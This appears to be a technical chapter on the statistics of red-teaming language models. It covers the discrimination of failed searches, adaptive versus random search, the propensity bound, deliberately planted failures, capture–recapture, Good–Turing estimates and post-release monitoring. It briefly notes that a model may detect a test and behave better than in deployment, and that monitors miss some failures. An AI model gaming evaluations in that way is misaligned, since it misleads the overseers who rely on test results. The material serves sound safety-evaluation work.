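Kaur offers a way to measure the evidence from a failed search. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a search finds harm if the model's risk is elevated, and $q_0$ the chance if its risk is acceptable. One failed search multiplies the odds of elevated risk by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. Kaur calls the size of this change, in bits, the discrimination of the search:

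$$\kappa=\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

Each bit halves the odds. The rates in this table are illustrative, and Kaur did not measure them on any real search:

| Failed searches | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Evidence | Odds of elevated risk fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 2.92 bits | 7.6 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 bits | 1 |

All three searches succeed 90% of the time on a risky model, so an attack success rate would make them look equally good. But one failure of the search in the top row is worth more than five failures of the next, which succeeds almost as often on an acceptable model. It is also worth about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts, if the question is whether a model's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. (A search here means a whole campaign, not a single prompt.)

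To estimate $q_1$, a team needs a positive control, a model known to have the failure. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them. A few trials aren't enough. If nine of ten searches succeed on the control, the estimate of $q_1$ is 0.9, but its 95% lower limit is only 0.61. With $q_0=0.1$, a failed search would reduce the odds by a factor of 9 at the estimate but only 2.3 at the lower limit.

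$q_0$ is harder to estimate because the estimate requires a model whose risk is known to be acceptable. An upper limit on $q_0$ is enough for a cautious calculation because it gives a lower limit on $\kappa$. The result will still be too optimistic if the real model detects the test and behaves better than the control did.

### Random and adaptive testing compared

Uesato and colleagues made an early comparison of adaptive search and random testing, using agents trained to drive a simulated car or keep a simulated human body standing. Their adaptive search used a network to predict which starting situations would lead to failure. Because the finished agents rarely failed, they trained the network mostly on data from earlier, weaker versions of the same agents. For each test, the search drew many random situations and ran the agent in the one with the highest predicted risk.

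| Episodes needed | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, adaptive search | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate within a factor of 3, adaptive sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

In the median over five agents, the search found a first failure with 198 times fewer episodes in driving and 3,100 times fewer in standing. For estimating the failure rate, the reductions were only about 14-fold in driving and 34-fold in standing, because an accurate estimate requires samples from every weakness that contributes much to the rate, while finding one failure requires reaching only one weakness.

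Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random standing episodes, which is good evidence that the adaptive sampler had not missed a common kind of failure. They also replayed the situations in which the agent had failed during training. This often found failures efficiently, but it found none for one of the standing agents, apparently because that agent had learned to handle those situations.

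Recent comparisons on language models show smaller gains. *ProEval* (2026) compared ways of generating reasoning questions, with the same model writing the questions at the same temperature. On maths problems, the adaptive methods needed fewer than 8 questions to get a first wrong answer, while random methods needed 11 to 27. Some of the difference could come from mistakes by the question-writing model, since a question with a wrong answer key can make a correct reply look like a failure.

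*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) tested AI assistants that answer questions about meetings. It gave six versions of a search the same evaluator and the same budget of 200 questions, and ran each version three times on each of five transcripts. The share of questions that exposed a failure was:

| Way of choosing questions | Failures found |
|---|---|
| Full adaptive search | 7.1% |
| Search in the style of PAIR, an existing method | 6.5% |
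| Full search without its coverage component | 6.2% |
| Search along a single dimension | 5.2% |
| Fixed bank of questions | 4.5% |
| Full search without its planner | 2.9% |

The full search found about 14 failures per run, compared with 9 for the fixed bank. Without its planner, the search did worse than the fixed bank, so adapting to earlier results does not guarantee improvement. The difference between the top two versions is small compared with the variation between runs.

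The advantage can be larger when a tester can run only a few tests from a fixed collection. With a budget of 50, the adaptive strategies in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) achieved 66% to 86% of the result of an ideal strategy that knew the outcomes in advance, compared with about 24% for random and uniform choices. The paper warns that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied or representative ones.

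*Where World Models Break* (2026) tested models that predict how an environment will change. With 64 queries per run, random search found a sufficiently bad failure in 10.9% of runs, while two adaptive methods found one in 40.6% and 54.7%.

Noise can eliminate adaptive search's advantage over random search. In *CADAQUES* (2026), a physics example, an adaptive strategy missed the correct region in five of ten runs, while random search missed it in one. A noisy measurement had made the wrong place look promising, and the strategy kept sampling there. A red-team search could get stuck in the same way if its judge wrongly gives a harmless answer a high score.

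Adaptive methods can also decide which prompts to repeat. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses information from the prompt itself, rather than a pilot's failures alone, to predict where more samples will reveal failures. This approach found more hidden failures with a limited budget.

### The propensity bound

A search result can sometimes give a lower limit on a failure probability, even if the original model never failed during the search. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, developed a method for this called the propensity bound. Like importance sampling, it draws outputs from a proposal $q$ that fails more readily than the original model $p$. In the version that Burzyński and colleagues describe, each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns the reward

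$$R(x,y)=\lambda S(x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)$$

The score $S$ is zero if the output fully meets the description of the failure and negative otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts. The average reward under the proposal then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(x,y)]\;\le\;\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\right]$$

If every other output scores far below zero, $e^{\lambda S}$ is about 1 for failures and 0 for everything else, so the right-hand side is nearly the logarithm of the per-prompt failure probability. (Outputs that come close to meeting the description add a little to it.)

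For example, suppose the proposal produces only failures, and their log-probabilities are on average 12 lower under the original model than under the proposal. The original model's failure probability is then at least $e^{-12}$, or about 6 in a million. This method takes the geometric mean of the weights $p/q$, which is never larger than the ordinary average used in importance sampling.

A poor proposal makes the lower limit too low but doesn't invalidate it. In the earlier example of a model that gives dangerous instructions as prose or as code, a proposal that wrote only the prose answers would give a lower limit of 0.000001, a tenth of the true probability. A tester still needs to allow for sampling error. After choosing the best prompt, the tester should estimate the limit again with fresh outputs, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

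3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that introduces research groups to job-seekers, briefly describes the method's results. Transluce trained agents to search for prompts with a high propensity bound on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The agents found previously unknown behaviours, including models that encouraged self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts.

The limit applies to the prompts found by the search. Transluce's Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the techniques don't show how likely those situations are in the real world. If a developer knows that such prompts make up at least one message in 10 million, and each has at least a 1% chance of causing a failure, the failure rate in deployment is at least one in a billion. Without a figure for how common the prompts are, the only lower limit the search gives on that rate is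 zero.

### Planting known failures

We can get some idea of how much a search has missed by counting types of failure, but this requires a rule for deciding when two failures are of the same type. *ProbeLLM* (2026) distinguishes a failure case, which is one wrong output, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern that covers many cases. If the rule for grouping cases into modes is too broad, any search will seem to have found nearly everything.

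A developer can check how much a red team misses by planting failures. It trains copies of the model to fail on certain rare kinds of prompt, then gives them to the team without revealing which kinds. Suppose the team finds 14 of 20 planted failures. Its detection rate is 70%, with a 95% lower limit of 49% if the 20 results are independent. If the same search finds 35 types of real failure, a rough estimate of the total is $35/0.7=50$.

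The average can hide a large difference between common and rare failures. The team might have found all ten of the planted failures that occur on one prompt in 1,000, but only four of the ten that occur on one in a million. The 70% would then greatly overstate the search's chance of finding a failure that occurs on one prompt in a billion. Developers can also only plant failures they have thought of, and training may make these easier to trigger than failures that arise by accident. This check is most useful when the search does badly, because a team that misses most of the planted failures has little reason to trust its clean results.

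### Comparing two searches

Another check, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. Software engineers have used it to estimate the number of faults in a program from the overlap between the faults that independent inspectors find (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026, *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*).

Suppose one red team finds 40 types of failure and another finds 50, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's types, so if it is equally good at finding every type, its 50 types are about half of the total:

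$$\frac{40\times 50}{20}=100$$

Together the teams found 70 types, which leaves about 30 unseen. The total has a standard error of about 11.

But some failures are easier to find than others, and both teams will tend to find the easy ones. Suppose there are really 200 types:

| | Number of types | Found by team A | Found by team B | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 24 | 30 | 18 |
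| Hard | 160 | 16 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 50 | 20 |

The teams would see the same 40, 50 and 20, and their estimate of 100 would be half the true number. If there were another 1,000 types that neither team could reach, the estimate would still be 100. Using two very different methods helps, but if each team concentrates on its own subjects, the overlap may be unusually small and the estimate too high.

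A version for a single search estimates the number of unseen types as $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to count useful changes to prompts, although it presents the result as the total, omitting the types already found. The paper states that the estimate tends to be low and covers only what the same sampling process could still draw.

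### Counting types seen only once

It is more practical to estimate how often the same search would find a new type of failure. The Good–Turing estimate does this by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of tests. Suppose a team stops training its attacker model and draws 10,000 independent prompts from it. If the tests reveal 40 types of failure, 12 of which appear only once, the next prompt has about a $12/10{,}000=0.12\%$ chance of revealing a new type.

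To see why this works, let $p_i$ be the chance that one test reveals type $i$. On average, the estimate and the true chance of a new type after $n$ tests are

$$\text{estimate: }\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},\qquad \text{truth: }\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

These are nearly equal, with the estimate slightly higher. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore call the estimate an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples, so it is not a 95% confidence bound.

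General error guarantees are too loose for rare failures. For example, one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) includes a term of $\sqrt{\ln(4/\gamma)/N}$ for how far the true chance may differ from its average. With $N=10{,}000$ tests and $\gamma=0.05$, that term is about 2 percentage points, or 17 times the estimate of 0.12%.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a 95% upper bound that remains valid even if the tester checks it after every test and stops when it looks good enough. Imagine a gambler who bets that the chance of a new type is below $u$. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by

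$$1+\lambda(u-Z)$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the test reveals a new type and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. While the true chance is at least $u$, these bets don't favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount. If that happens, the tester can conclude that the chance is below $u$. With $u=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, it takes 32 tests in a row without a new type, since $1.1^{32}\approx21$. One new type cuts the money to a tenth. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so that a burst of early discoveries doesn't ruin it.

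They tried it on recorded sessions with AI coding agents, in which they had grouped the failures into 538 types. It took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the upper bound on the chance of a new type below 10%. Even this modest result took many sessions because at most about a fifth of them contained any failure. With a cheaper judge, they needed fewer trusted labels (896) but more sessions (8,943).

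The bound can also cover prompts from an adaptive search. The tester has to know the ratio of each prompt's probability in deployment to its probability in the search, and that ratio must have an upper limit. Mixing in enough prompts from the deployment distribution, as in a defensive mixture, guarantees such a limit. Li and colleagues also require every real failure to have some chance of getting a trusted label, because otherwise the judge could keep missing the same type of failure.

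A low estimate is weak evidence about the rarest failures. The 0.12% in the example could come from 12 unseen types with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, or from 1,200 with a probability of 1 in a million each, and the most harmful type might add almost nothing to the total. The estimate would also fall towards zero if an attacker kept asking the same question, because the attacker would soon stop finding new types.

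### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a released model replaces the search's prompts with real ones. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas explain that, if user reports are independent, the Good–Turing estimate then describes how often a user would meet a new defect, rather than what an automated testing program would find next. The reports must record every encounter, because an ordinary bug list, with one entry per defect, would make every defect look as if it had occurred once.

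Real use also provides far more samples. At a billion messages a day, a failure that occurs on average once in a billion messages has a 63% chance of occurring on the first day. If the monitor catches half of such failures, the chance that at least one occurs and is flagged that day is 39%. But a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce a million false alarms a day, so people could read only a fraction of the flagged outputs. They would also need to read a random sample of unflagged outputs to look for failures that the monitor misses.

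Monitoring can also detect changes, such as a new jailbreak spreading among users or a model update that makes an old failure more common. When the harm is mild, developers can often fix the problem after the first few cases. If a single failure could be a disaster, a monitor has to stop the output before it reaches the user, and developers need to test the monitor's reliability before release.
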